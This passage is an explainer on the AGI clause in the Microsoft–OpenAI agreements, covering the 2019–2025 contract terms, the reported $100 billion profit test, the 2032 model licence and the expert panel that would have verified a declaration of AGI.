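# The AGI clause and the 2032 term in the Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

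## How did AGI come to be written into the Microsoft–OpenAI contract?

The AGI clause was a set of terms in the contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, that ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording on OpenAI's website from the first deal in July 2019 to 27 April 2026, when the companies dropped the AGI condition. The best-known version dates from 28 October 2025 and required an independent panel of experts to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. It also let Microsoft keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032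 whether or not AGI came first, and the companies kept that date when they dropped the AGI condition. In the same agreement, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

These terms tied a great deal of money to the arrival of AGI, which nobody could predict. A company's willingness to accept a cut-off at AGI depends partly on when it expects AGI, so the contracts may be some evidence of what each side believed. They also reflect everything else the two companies were negotiating, and those negotiations started from OpenAI's unusual corporate structure.

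Much of the public record on the early deals comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued it in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose and accused Microsoft of helping. Both companies denied the claims, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026. GeekWire, a technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and cautioned that they were a partial record chosen to support Musk's claims. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short news item, reports that the trial also made the 36-page contract of 2019 public. The contracts of 2021 and 2023 are known mainly through testimony, memos, OpenAI's statements and the press.

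### A nonprofit with a growing computing bill

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It ran its first experiments on Amazon's cloud. According to a Microsoft slide deck, Amazon's terms were $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds. In August 2016 Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a donation from Microsoft of $50 million in computing over three years, and by November OpenAI had made Microsoft's Azure its main cloud.

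The arrangement became strained within about a year. In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers with Nvidia's latest chips to train a system to beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives decided this would cost too much, and OpenAI took the project to Google. By January 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was complaining to colleagues that OpenAI treated the company like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, added that he had seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI on a visit a year earlier.

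OpenAI meanwhile had concluded that donations would not cover its costs. It expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and it found no existing legal form that would let it raise that much while keeping its mission first. In March 2019 it therefore created OpenAI LP, a for-profit partnership controlled by the nonprofit, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Its announcement set out the rules (OpenAI, 2019).

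Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, which was 100 in the first round, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. TechCrunch gave the example at the time of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap only after producing $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor separately and expected the multiples to fall in later rounds.

The nonprofit's board kept control. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only directors without a stake could vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. Every investor agreed in writing that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. In the term sheet that Altman sent Musk in August 2018, listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), OpenAI had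 already advised investors to treat their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI.

### Why the licence stopped at AGI

On 22 July 2019 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Fortune (2019) reported that the partnership aimed to build computers that could learn new skills and complete varied tasks as people do, whereas existing AI learned specific jobs such as recognising images.

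The contract gave Microsoft a licence to use OpenAI's technology. In its post on the deal, OpenAI (2019) wrote that building a product, the obvious way to pay for computing, would have changed its focus. It planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

The limit in that phrase follows from OpenAI's mission. OpenAI existed to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and an unlimited licence would have given one listed company commercial rights to the system the nonprofit was supposed to steward. The profit cap could not have prevented this, because it limits what an investor earns from its stake in OpenAI, not what it earns by putting OpenAI's technology into its own products or renting out the computers that run it. In November 2023 VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's web page about its structure, where OpenAI wrote that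 Microsoft had accepted a capped stake and had agreed to OpenAI's request to leave AGI technologies and their governance to the nonprofit "and the rest of humanity".

Microsoft had its own reasons to sign. In June 2019 Scott wrote to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training AI models. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the deal. That month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board for the $1 billion. According to GeekWire's report of Scott's testimony, the memo described Microsoft as "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, and part of the case was that Azure needed a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build. Gates would have preferred to develop AI in-house.

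Hood wrote in an email of 14 July 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and so neither very constraining nor very altruistic. She thought the real money, if OpenAI succeeded, would come from Azure revenue. On that reasoning, excluding AGI was probably a small concession for Microsoft in 2019, because the income it cared about would begin long before AGI, and its head of AI research had reported no sign of AGI after his visit. This is an inference from the surrounding correspondence, in which the executives discussed Google, Azure and the cap. How much they valued the exclusion, if at all, is unknown.

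### What Microsoft's $13 billion bought

According to Quartz, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. In return it received several rights, and the differences between them were central to the later bargaining.

The 2019 deal made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI had to run its systems on Azure, so a good part of the money it raised or earned went back to Microsoft as payment for computing. Microsoft also received the commercial licence and an option to invest a second billion. Less visibly, it gained approval rights over what the partnership agreement called "Major Decisions": changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions required the consent of limited partners holding a majority of the contributed capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85% of it.

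Exclusivity over the technology is separate from exclusivity over the cloud. In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, and Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured". Altman explained to him by text message that October that Microsoft had received a copy of GPT-3 to use in its own products, and that OpenAI could still sell access to the model. The licence prevented other companies from obtaining the same rights as Microsoft. Altman also told Musk that he saw no way to compete with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft was the source that demanded the least compromise.

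In February 2021, Altman told Microsoft's negotiators that OpenAI was happy to move a long way from the draft terms and that he wanted to make them "a bunch of money". They closed the round in March, for up to $2 billion, and did not disclose it publicly until January 2023. Commercial pressure on OpenAI grew after the deal. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that in 2022 Altman told her the company had to reach $100 million in revenue to keep Microsoft's investments coming.

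The $10 billion round followed in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that the round gave Microsoft exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's intellectual property and the right to place 20 engineers at OpenAI during the first three years. Nadella acknowledged in court that one in ten engineers at OpenAI would then be a Microsoft employee.

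Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, also told the court that the 2023 terms widened Microsoft's access to include AGI. This seems to conflict with two statements by OpenAI. Later in 2023, in a description quoted by VentureBeat, the company said an AGI system was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". In its October 2025 announcement, it listed rights to post-AGI models among the things that had changed. OpenAI made these statements two years apart and they are consistent with each other, so they deserve more weight on this point than opposing counsel's summary.

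Microsoft also received a share of OpenAI's revenue, owed whether or not OpenAI made a profit. TechCrunch's *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* gives the reported rate as 20%. Microsoft in turn reportedly paid OpenAI about 20% of its revenue from Bing and from the Azure service that sells OpenAI's models. According to the leaked figures, Microsoft received $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.8 million in the first three quarters of 2025, apparently net of what it paid OpenAI.

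### Dependence and the $92 billion memo

When Nadella testified on 11 May 2026, Molo confronted him with an internal email from April 2022, written while Microsoft was preparing the $10 billion investment. In it, Nadella said he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* explains that IBM built its personal computer in the 1980s but left the operating system to Microsoft, then a small supplier, which ended up with the more valuable business.

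GeekWire reported from the courtroom that Nadella said Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and was taking on a massive dependency on OpenAI. He called the investment a one-way door. Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so its own AI teams went short of computing. He therefore wanted guaranteed access to the intellectual property from the partnership, and he wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge as well.

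An AGI cut-off is awkward for a company in that position because it removes access to the partner's technology just when that technology is worth most. Nadella does not make this point about the clause itself in the reported testimony. But his account shows why Microsoft would care more about the clause in 2025 than in 2019, when it could still have left the partnership with a loss of $1 billion.

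The size of the return Microsoft expected became public the same day. In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent the board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the figure as a target in Microsoft's planning documents. In the contract's terms, which Luciano-Adams sets out, it was a "target redemption amount", the total OpenAI could pay Microsoft before Microsoft's claim on profits ended. This capped Microsoft's return at about seven times its investment. Nadella confirmed the numbers and objected that the return could as easily have been zero.

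The cap was also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025, on top of adjustments for inflation, until OpenAI had paid it off. After four 20% increases, an unpaid $92 billion would have grown to about $190 billion.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated the effect on the charity. OpenAI would have had to distribute $275 billion to meet every holder's target, and the nonprofit's share of that was $6.08 billion, or 2.2%. The nonprofit would receive everything beyond the $275 billion, but each annual increase in the targets delayed that point. Schizer's argument leaves out what this residual claim might have been worth if OpenAI had become as valuable as its founders hoped. His figures still support Hood's 2019 remark that the cap constrained very little.

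The 2023 agreement reportedly also tied AGI to profits. Willison quotes press accounts of documents that OpenAI gave investors. According to these accounts, the companies would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum owed to its earliest investors.

### The position before the talks of 2025

According to Marketing AI Institute's *What Counts as AGI?*, a summary written while the companies were negotiating, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's models through 2030 or until OpenAI decided that it had achieved AGI, whichever came first. The nonprofit's board would make that decision, as VentureBeat reported in 2023 and TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* still described it in September 2025.

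The sources differ on what would have happened if OpenAI's board had decided that a system was AGI. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that such a system would fall outside Microsoft's licence, which applied only to pre-AGI technology. On a narrow reading, Microsoft would have kept GPT-4 and its successors but not the system the board had called AGI. According to TechRepublic, the existing licences and commercial terms would have ended altogether. Either outcome would have been serious for Microsoft, because Azure, the Office programs, the coding service GitHub and the Copilot assistants all relied on OpenAI, and its products needed each new generation of models.

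In November 2023, Microsoft learned how quickly OpenAI's small board, which would also have decided whether AGI had arrived, could act without consulting it. The board fired Altman on November 17, and Murati warned Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Microsoft was the largest investor, but it had no board seat or vote, and the directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors. Altman was back within days, after Nadella had offered to hire him and any staff who left. Nadella and Scott gave their opinions on candidates for the new board, though Nadella told the court that the board could have ignored their views.

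### What each side wanted

OpenAI wanted to get rid of the capped-profit structure. It announced the plan, known internally as Project Watershed, on 27 December 2024 and revised it in May 2025. OpenAI (2025) then said that the nonprofit would keep control and that the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The companies call this change the recapitalisation because it replaced capped claims on profit with ordinary shares. The old structure made it difficult for OpenAI to raise as much investment as it needed, and the press was already discussing a stock-market listing.

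Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on acquisitions and investments, testified that Microsoft's right to approve OpenAI's Major Decisions covered the recapitalisation. He also said that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval, but such a right affects what a partner asks for in the first place. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could each also have blocked the restructuring, as Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* noted.

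In the talks, OpenAI also wanted more freedom over where and how it sold its models, tighter controls on how Microsoft deployed them, and a larger share of the revenue, according to Marketing AI Institute, which drew on reports by Bloomberg and TechCrunch. OpenAI was also seeking more computing power than Microsoft could supply and considering deals with Google and Oracle.

Microsoft wanted to keep its access after AGI and was reportedly also seeking a stake in the low to mid-30 percent range. By then it had a large business to protect, with direct revenue from the partnership of about $9.5 billion through March 2025, according to Wetter.

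Each company therefore had leverage over the other. Microsoft could withhold its consent to the recapitalisation, and OpenAI's board could, on paper, end Microsoft's rights by finding that AGI had arrived. In 2025 there were reports that people at OpenAI were considering using that power. Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* mentions claims that OpenAI planned to declare AGI early, and so free itself from Microsoft, by releasing a coding agent (a program that writes and tests software on its own) more capable than an advanced human programmer.

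Windows Central describes these reports as claims and cites no document or named witness. The plan would also have been hard to justify, because programming is one occupation and the Charter's definition of AGI refers to most economically valuable work. If the reported profit test was in force, the board would also have had to argue that the system could earn around $100 billion. So even if the story is accurate, it is poor evidence that OpenAI's leaders thought AGI was near. It fits at least as well with negotiators who saw a loosely worded clause as a bargaining chip. OpenAI's motive may not have mattered much to Microsoft, since a contested declaration could have tied up its licence in a long dispute.

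On 11 September 2025 the two companies signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding and gave themselves 45 days to settle the final terms.

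## What did the October 2025 agreement give each company, and until when?

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the final terms on 28 October 2025. Most of what outsiders know about those terms comes from a single post, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, which both companies published in near-identical wording (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2025). It has a few paragraphs and eleven bullet points.

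The contract does not appear to be public. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated the next day, lists the post as an exhibit but not the contract. Microsoft "furnished" the post instead of filing it, which under US securities law spares a company one kind of liability for misleading statements. The post is the companies' own summary of a longer document, so small differences in its wording may mean less than they would in a contract.

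The table lists each right or limit and what would have ended it, according to the post. IP stands for intellectual property, and the API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models.

| Right or limit | Holder | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to OpenAI's models and products, including models made after AGI | Microsoft | Fixed date: end of 2032 |
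| Rights to research IP | Microsoft | Verified declaration or end of 2030, whichever came first |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's IP rights | Microsoft | AGI; no date |
| Azure's exclusivity over the API | Microsoft | AGI; Altman separately gave 2030 |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Microsoft | Verified declaration |
| About 27% of OpenAI | Microsoft | Nothing |
| Freedom to pursue AGI alone or with others | Microsoft | No end stated |
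| Compute thresholds on AGI work that uses OpenAI's IP | A limit on Microsoft | Declaration of AGI |
| Consumer hardware outside Microsoft's rights | OpenAI | No end stated |
| Joint products with third parties | OpenAI | No end stated |
| API sales to US national security customers on any cloud | OpenAI | No end stated |
| Release of open-weight models | OpenAI | No end stated |
| Purchase of a further $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft, as seller | No date in the post |

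### The size of Microsoft's stake

Microsoft held a stake of roughly 27% in the new public benefit corporation, worth about $135 billion. The percentage is on an as-converted diluted basis, which counts every security that can turn into ordinary shares as if it had already done so. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5%. Microsoft had reportedly wanted a stake in the low to mid-30s in percentage terms, so it may have received roughly what it asked for if that demand referred to its stake before those rounds.

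Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032* put OpenAI's value at $500 billion and the stake of the OpenAI Foundation, the renamed nonprofit that controls the company, at about $130 billion. Microsoft's 27% stake was therefore slightly larger.

The shares removed the 2023 contract's $92 billion cap on Microsoft's return. The stake was already worth more than that on paper and could keep growing. By the end of December 2025, Microsoft had paid in $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, according to its quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Satya Nadella said in an interview that the stake was illiquid and that Microsoft did not plan to sell it.

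According to the same quarterly report, Microsoft calculates its share of OpenAI's profits and losses from what it would receive if OpenAI sold its net assets at book value and closed. It uses this method because its rights in a liquidation differ from its share of ownership. So if OpenAI failed, Microsoft might receive more or less than 27% of what remained.

In exchange, Microsoft supported the recapitalisation. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, described the talks with Microsoft as OpenAI's main obstacle to completing it. SoftBank, Thrive and other investors had made part of their funding conditional on the change, so Microsoft's agreement released that money.

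### Three clocks

Before October 2025, Microsoft's main rights had the same end date. Microsoft (2025) wrote in January that its access to OpenAI's IP, the revenue sharing and the exclusivity of the API would continue through 2030. According to press reports on the contract, AGI could end Microsoft's rights sooner. The October agreement set separate timetables for the licence, the research and the exclusivity.

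**The models-and-products licence** ran through 2032, two years longer than before, and now included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". In the 2019 deal, OpenAI had licensed only its pre-AGI technology. Anurag Rana, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Bloomberg that the licence was the most important part of the new agreement, because Microsoft was using OpenAI's or Anthropic's models in its Copilot products while it developed its own.

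Two days after the announcement, Nadella said on Brad Gerstner's investors' podcast BG2 (*All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special*) that Microsoft would have royalty-free access for seven more years, which he compared to having a frontier model for free. Microsoft could put the model into GitHub, its office software and its consumer assistant, and train it further on its own data.

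Microsoft's rights to **research IP** lasted until the expert panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The old rule for all of Microsoft's rights was similar, except that OpenAI's board decided whether AGI had been reached. The new agreement extended Microsoft's rights to the technology it sells but kept the earlier end date for the methods behind that technology.

Until AGI, Microsoft's IP rights were exclusive and OpenAI's API ran only on Azure. If this exclusivity had ended, Microsoft would have kept access to all the same models, but OpenAI could presumably have licensed them to Amazon or Google and offered its API on their clouds.

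The post has no calendar date for the exclusivity, but Sam Altman gave one for the API. When Gerstner suggested on the podcast that OpenAI could not distribute its leading models on other large clouds until 2032, Altman replied that OpenAI would keep "stateless APIs" exclusively on Azure through 2030. The earlier contract would also have ended in 2030.

A stateless API keeps no memory between requests, so the customer stores the history in its own database and its software sends the model everything it needs each time. Nadella told Gerstner that businesses building applications want this kind of API because they can combine it with other cloud services, which Microsoft also sells. The word "stateless" does not appear in the October post, but it does appear in a joint statement from February 2026, in which Microsoft and OpenAI answered questions about OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon.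 They wrote that stateless API calls resulting from that partnership would still run on Azure, and that the October terms had not changed. If so, Azure's exclusivity was narrower from the start than the October wording suggests, and services that remember a customer's earlier work could run elsewhere.

Some accounts merged these timetables. Creative Strategies' *Microsoft Redefines Scale* described the deal as exclusive access to OpenAI's models through 2032 or until AGI. Under the agreement, AGI would end Microsoft's exclusivity but not its licence.

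If the panel had verified AGI in the middle of 2028, Microsoft would have lost OpenAI's models that year on the merged reading. Under the terms in the post, it would have lost its exclusivity and its access to research, but it would have kept the models, including new ones, for another four and a half years. If nobody had declared AGI, Microsoft's research rights would have ended at the end of 2030, as would Azure's exclusivity on the API if Altman's date was right, but the licence would have lasted two more years.

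### Which technology counted as research

The companies defined research IP as the "confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". They gave models meant only for internal deployment or research as an example. They then listed what it left out:

- model architecture, the design of the network;
- model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour;
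- inference code, the software that runs a trained model;
- fine-tuning code, the software for training it further on a narrower task;
- IP related to data-centre hardware and software.

Suppose OpenAI had found a new way to train models to check their own reasoning, tried it on a prototype that only its staff used, and then used it to train a model for sale. The technique and the prototype would have been research IP, but the weights, architecture and code of the model on sale would not. If the panel had verified AGI a year later, Microsoft would have lost its rights to the technique and the prototype. It could still have run and fine-tuned the model on sale, and it would have received later products through 2032.

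With the weights and code, Microsoft could run a model on its own servers and adapt it for hospitals or programmers without OpenAI's help. Weights and code are much less useful for building a better model from scratch, which depends on how a laboratory selects data, in what order it trains, and what it learned from failed runs. After a verified declaration of AGI, Microsoft would therefore have depended on OpenAI for each new generation of the technology. Nadella had worried in 2022 about becoming IBM to OpenAI's Microsoft, and the 2032 licence dealt with only part of that problem. It protected Microsoft's products, but Microsoft's access to the methods for making the models would end in 2030 at the latest.

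Microsoft could learn a good deal before then. Nolan pointed out that the research rights let it see OpenAI's training infrastructure and optimisation methods, which it could apply to its own models. The companies did not explain whether, once the rights ended, Microsoft would have had to stop using methods it had already learned. Such a ban would probably have been hard to enforce, since Microsoft's engineers would have remembered much of what they had learned.

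Microsoft's licence covered models made after AGI, but models that OpenAI kept for its own use counted as research IP, and Microsoft's right to research IP ended once AGI was verified. On a plain reading, OpenAI could then have sold a weaker system and kept its strongest one in-house, without giving Microsoft access. The contract may contain a rule against this, and OpenAI had a strong reason to sell its best systems because it needed the revenue to pay for computing. But the first major use of an AGI might have been OpenAI's own research, and the published terms do not clearly give Microsoft a share in that.

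Press accounts disagreed about Microsoft's rights to the model weights. Ars Technica's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* reported that Microsoft held rights to the weights, architecture, inference code and fine-tuning code only until the panel confirmed AGI or through 2030. This contradicts the post, in which those items are excluded from research IP and Microsoft "retains" its rights to them.

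The weights and code of released models belonged with the 2032 licence. The sentence about the exceptions gives no date, which may explain the confusion, but the same article had just reported the 2032 date. A licence to models through 2032 would also be of little use without the weights and the code to run them. The later amendment supports this reading too. In April 2026 Microsoft wrote that it would "continue" to have a licence to OpenAI's IP for models and products through 2032.

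The Decoder's article described the exceptions correctly, but its closing summary mistakenly extended the research rights to 2032 as well. Nolan correctly wrote that Microsoft's rights to the weights of production models last until 2032. She also wrote that Microsoft would not have the weights or core architecture of models that counted as research. That goes further than the post, in which Microsoft had rights to research IP, including internal models, until AGI verification or the end of 2030.

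The exception for data-centre technology attracted less attention. According to Longport's account of a November 2025 interview with Nadella, Microsoft's licence covered OpenAI's system-level work, including chip design, and excluded only consumer hardware. Microsoft was already designing its own AI chip, Maia, and could also use OpenAI's designs.

### Microsoft's freedom to build AGI

Under the new agreement, Microsoft could pursue AGI alone or with other companies. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* described an earlier ban on pursuing AGI without OpenAI, and The Decoder reported that the ban would have lasted until 2030. By then Microsoft had an in-house team, Microsoft AI, and a growing relationship with Anthropic, whose Claude models it had added to its office software.

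Under the one remaining limit, Microsoft's models would be subject to "compute thresholds" if it used OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before anyone had declared AGI. The companies said these thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. They gave no number or unit, but the comparison suggests a limit on the size of the computing cluster.

Tom's Hardware read the thresholds as a deliberate limit on Microsoft, which is the most natural reading. On that reading, Microsoft could use OpenAI's methods for models up to a certain scale, but not to overtake OpenAI with a much larger one. The post does not rule out that crossing a threshold instead triggers other duties, such as notifying a partner or paying a fee. In either case, the thresholds would not have affected Microsoft at once, because they were set above the scale of existing models. They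 also did not apply to models that Microsoft built without OpenAI's IP, a condition that the Tom's Hardware summary omits.

The limit on scale would have ended when OpenAI declared AGI, with no mention of the panel, but the research rights would have ended only when the panel agreed. Read literally, this would have let Microsoft use OpenAI's methods at any scale while the panel deliberated. It would have been odd for OpenAI to accept that, so the blog post was more likely just loosely worded.

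### OpenAI's new freedoms

Much of what OpenAI gained was permission to work with companies other than Microsoft. It could develop products jointly with third parties, though any APIs developed this way had to run on Azure. Other joint products could run on any cloud. Gerstner gave OpenAI's open models, Sora video generator, Codex coding tool, agents and future wearable devices as examples of what it could now offer elsewhere. Altman agreed that OpenAI would distribute everything except the stateless API on other platforms.

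The agreement also let US government customers in national security buy access to the API on whichever cloud they used, as an exception to Azure's exclusivity. An agency with classified systems on Amazon's cloud, for instance, could use the API without moving those systems to Azure.

OpenAI also gained the right to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It needed Microsoft's agreement because an exclusive licence is worth less once the public can get a model for free. The models had to meet "requisite capability criteria", which the companies did not specify. The criteria might have limited open releases to weaker models, to protect Microsoft's business or for safety, or they might have set a minimum standard. An upper limit seems more likely, given Microsoft's interest in the licence.

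The agreement newly excluded consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights. OpenAI was planning its own devices, and Altman told Gerstner that he expected them to become a significant business. He described a device that a person would always carry, which would do tasks on its own and occasionally ask for guidance. The exclusion kept the designs of such devices from Microsoft, which makes computers itself. The 2032 licence would presumably still have covered the models running on the devices.

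Finally, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, meaning its right to supply any new capacity before OpenAI turned to another provider. In January 2025, Microsoft had already given up exclusivity over new capacity and kept only this right. It had also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. Fortune (2025) nevertheless reported the October change as the end of Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights, and the analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that it was a major concession.

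The concession in October was therefore smaller than these accounts suggest, and Microsoft had little use for what it gave up. Nadella told Gerstner that he had sometimes turned down OpenAI's requests, such as one for a very large data centre in a single place, because they did not suit Azure's other customers. OpenAI also promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, which protected Microsoft's sales.

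### Terms the companies left open

Microsoft's right to models made after AGI depended on "appropriate safety guardrails", and the companies did not explain who would decide what was appropriate. If the phrase only required Microsoft to test a model and monitor its use, the right was nearly as good as the one Microsoft already had. If OpenAI could set the conditions, it might have delayed a model or withheld some of its abilities, which would have weakened the licence for the post-AGI models that the extension covered. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because OpenAI had sought tighter control over Microsoft's use of its models during the negotiations.

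It is also unclear whether AGI would have ended Azure's exclusivity for every model, including those Microsoft had been selling for years, or only for models that came after AGI. The plain wording favours the broader reading. The companies did not specify whether exclusivity would have ended with OpenAI's declaration or only after the panel had verified it. Gerstner assumed on the podcast that verification was necessary, and neither Altman nor Nadella corrected him, which is weak evidence that he was right. The April 2026 amendment made the licence non-exclusive without waiting for AGI, so the companies never had to settle either question.

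## Who would have decided that AGI had arrived, and by what test?

The 2019 agreement, made when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. OpenAI's Charter uses almost the same wording but refers to "systems" in the plural.

That difference may be an accident of drafting, but it could have mattered. Suppose OpenAI had one model that outperformed lawyers, another that outperformed programmers, and so on through most of the economy. Together these models might have met the Charter's definition, but the contract seems to require a single system with all of their abilities. OpenAI could have replied that a product which sends each request to the right model is a single system, and the definition does not settle whether it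 is.

Other words in the definition are just as open to interpretation. "Humans" could mean average people, typical members of a profession or the best people in it. "Most" could refer to the number of occupations, the hours people work or the wages they earn. A measure based on hours would include a great deal of cooking, cleaning, driving and nursing, which software cannot do without a robot, while one based on wages would give more weight to finance, law and medicine.

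Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a column from early 2026, points out that laws or ethical concerns may keep a system out of hospitals and courtrooms, so nobody could observe whether it outperforms the people who work there. The column also asks what "most people" means, but in the contract "most" describes the work, not the people. The two readings give different tests, because a system could play the violin better than most people, who cannot play at all, and still play worse than nearly every professional.

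OpenAI did not always use the contract's definition of AGI in public. In its 2019 post about Microsoft's investment, it described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. It compared AGI to a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. An office assistant that did ordinary clerical, legal and programming work better than ordinary employees might have met the contract's definition but not this one, while a system that excelled at physics, mathematics and composition but could not do routine office work would have met only the public one.

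It is also unclear who applied the definition under the 2019 contract. By 2023 the decision belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit board, but the press accounts do not show that the board had this power from the start. That year Matt Levine, a financial columnist whom Willison quotes, imagined a future in which the board used this power to pay the investors their capped return and say "bye". The investors would have no legal recourse because they had agreed to the arrangement.

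The trial that made the contract public did not clarify the definition of AGI. According to The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. The jury had to consider whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, which did not require defining AGI.

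### The profit test

The 2023 profit test of about $100 billion became public in December 2024, when The Information described OpenAI's documents for investors. Other outlets then summarised its report, and their summaries differ in ways that would matter in a dispute.

In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI reaches AGI only when it has systems with "the ability to generate" the profits. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profits as an addition to the older definition, so a system would also have to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. In Neowin's *Microsoft and OpenAI redefine the meaning of AGI*, AGI arrives when OpenAI can make a $100 billion profit. The writer expects that if OpenAI is publicly listed, its quarterly accounts will show how close it is.

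If OpenAI had built a system that only designed very profitable drugs, it could have counted as AGI under the wording Willison quotes as soon as OpenAI showed that the system was capable of earning the money. It would have failed under The Decoder's version because drug design is a small part of the economy. Under Neowin's reading, OpenAI would probably have had to wait until the profits appeared in its accounts.

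The wording that Willison quotes is closest to the original report, so "ability" was probably in the documents. That word would have made the test a forecast. OpenAI could have predicted that a new system would earn profits of $10 billion a year for ten years, and Microsoft could have replied that competitors would force prices down within three years. The reports mention no period over which the system had to earn the money and no method for sharing out costs such as computing and staff. In any case, OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder.

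Profit is also a poor measure of general intelligence. Google's search advertising has earned far more than $100 billion in total, and nobody calls it AGI. A real AGI might earn little if several companies had one and competed on price. Adding the Charter's wording, as in The Decoder's version, excludes search advertising but makes it easier for a real AGI to fail the test, because a system could then outperform people at nearly everything and still not earn enough profit.

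The test makes more sense as protection for investors, since $100 billion was reportedly the most that the earliest of them could receive. If OpenAI could not declare AGI until its systems were able to earn that much, it could not easily use a declaration to escape its investors before it had the means to pay them. Microsoft's own maximum under the 2023 deal was close to that, at $92 billion, although it is not public how the companies arrived at $100 billion.

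A test of this kind could also have become harder to pass over time. Microsoft's maximum was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the contract referred to whatever the investors were entitled to, rather than a fixed sum, the amount OpenAI's systems had to be able to earn would have risen too.

The recapitalisation then removed the caps on returns, so there was no longer a maximum on which to base a test. The companies may have kept $100 billion as a fixed number, gone back to the 2019 wording or written something new. Ars Technica described the threshold in the past tense when it reported the October 2025 agreement, which suggests the profit test had been dropped, but the article cites no contract text.

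### How the panel would have worked

Under the October 2025 agreement, if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an expert panel would have to verify the declaration. If the panel agreed, Microsoft would lose its research rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. The companies' joint post described this procedure in one sentence, apart from the bullet points about the rights that depended on it.

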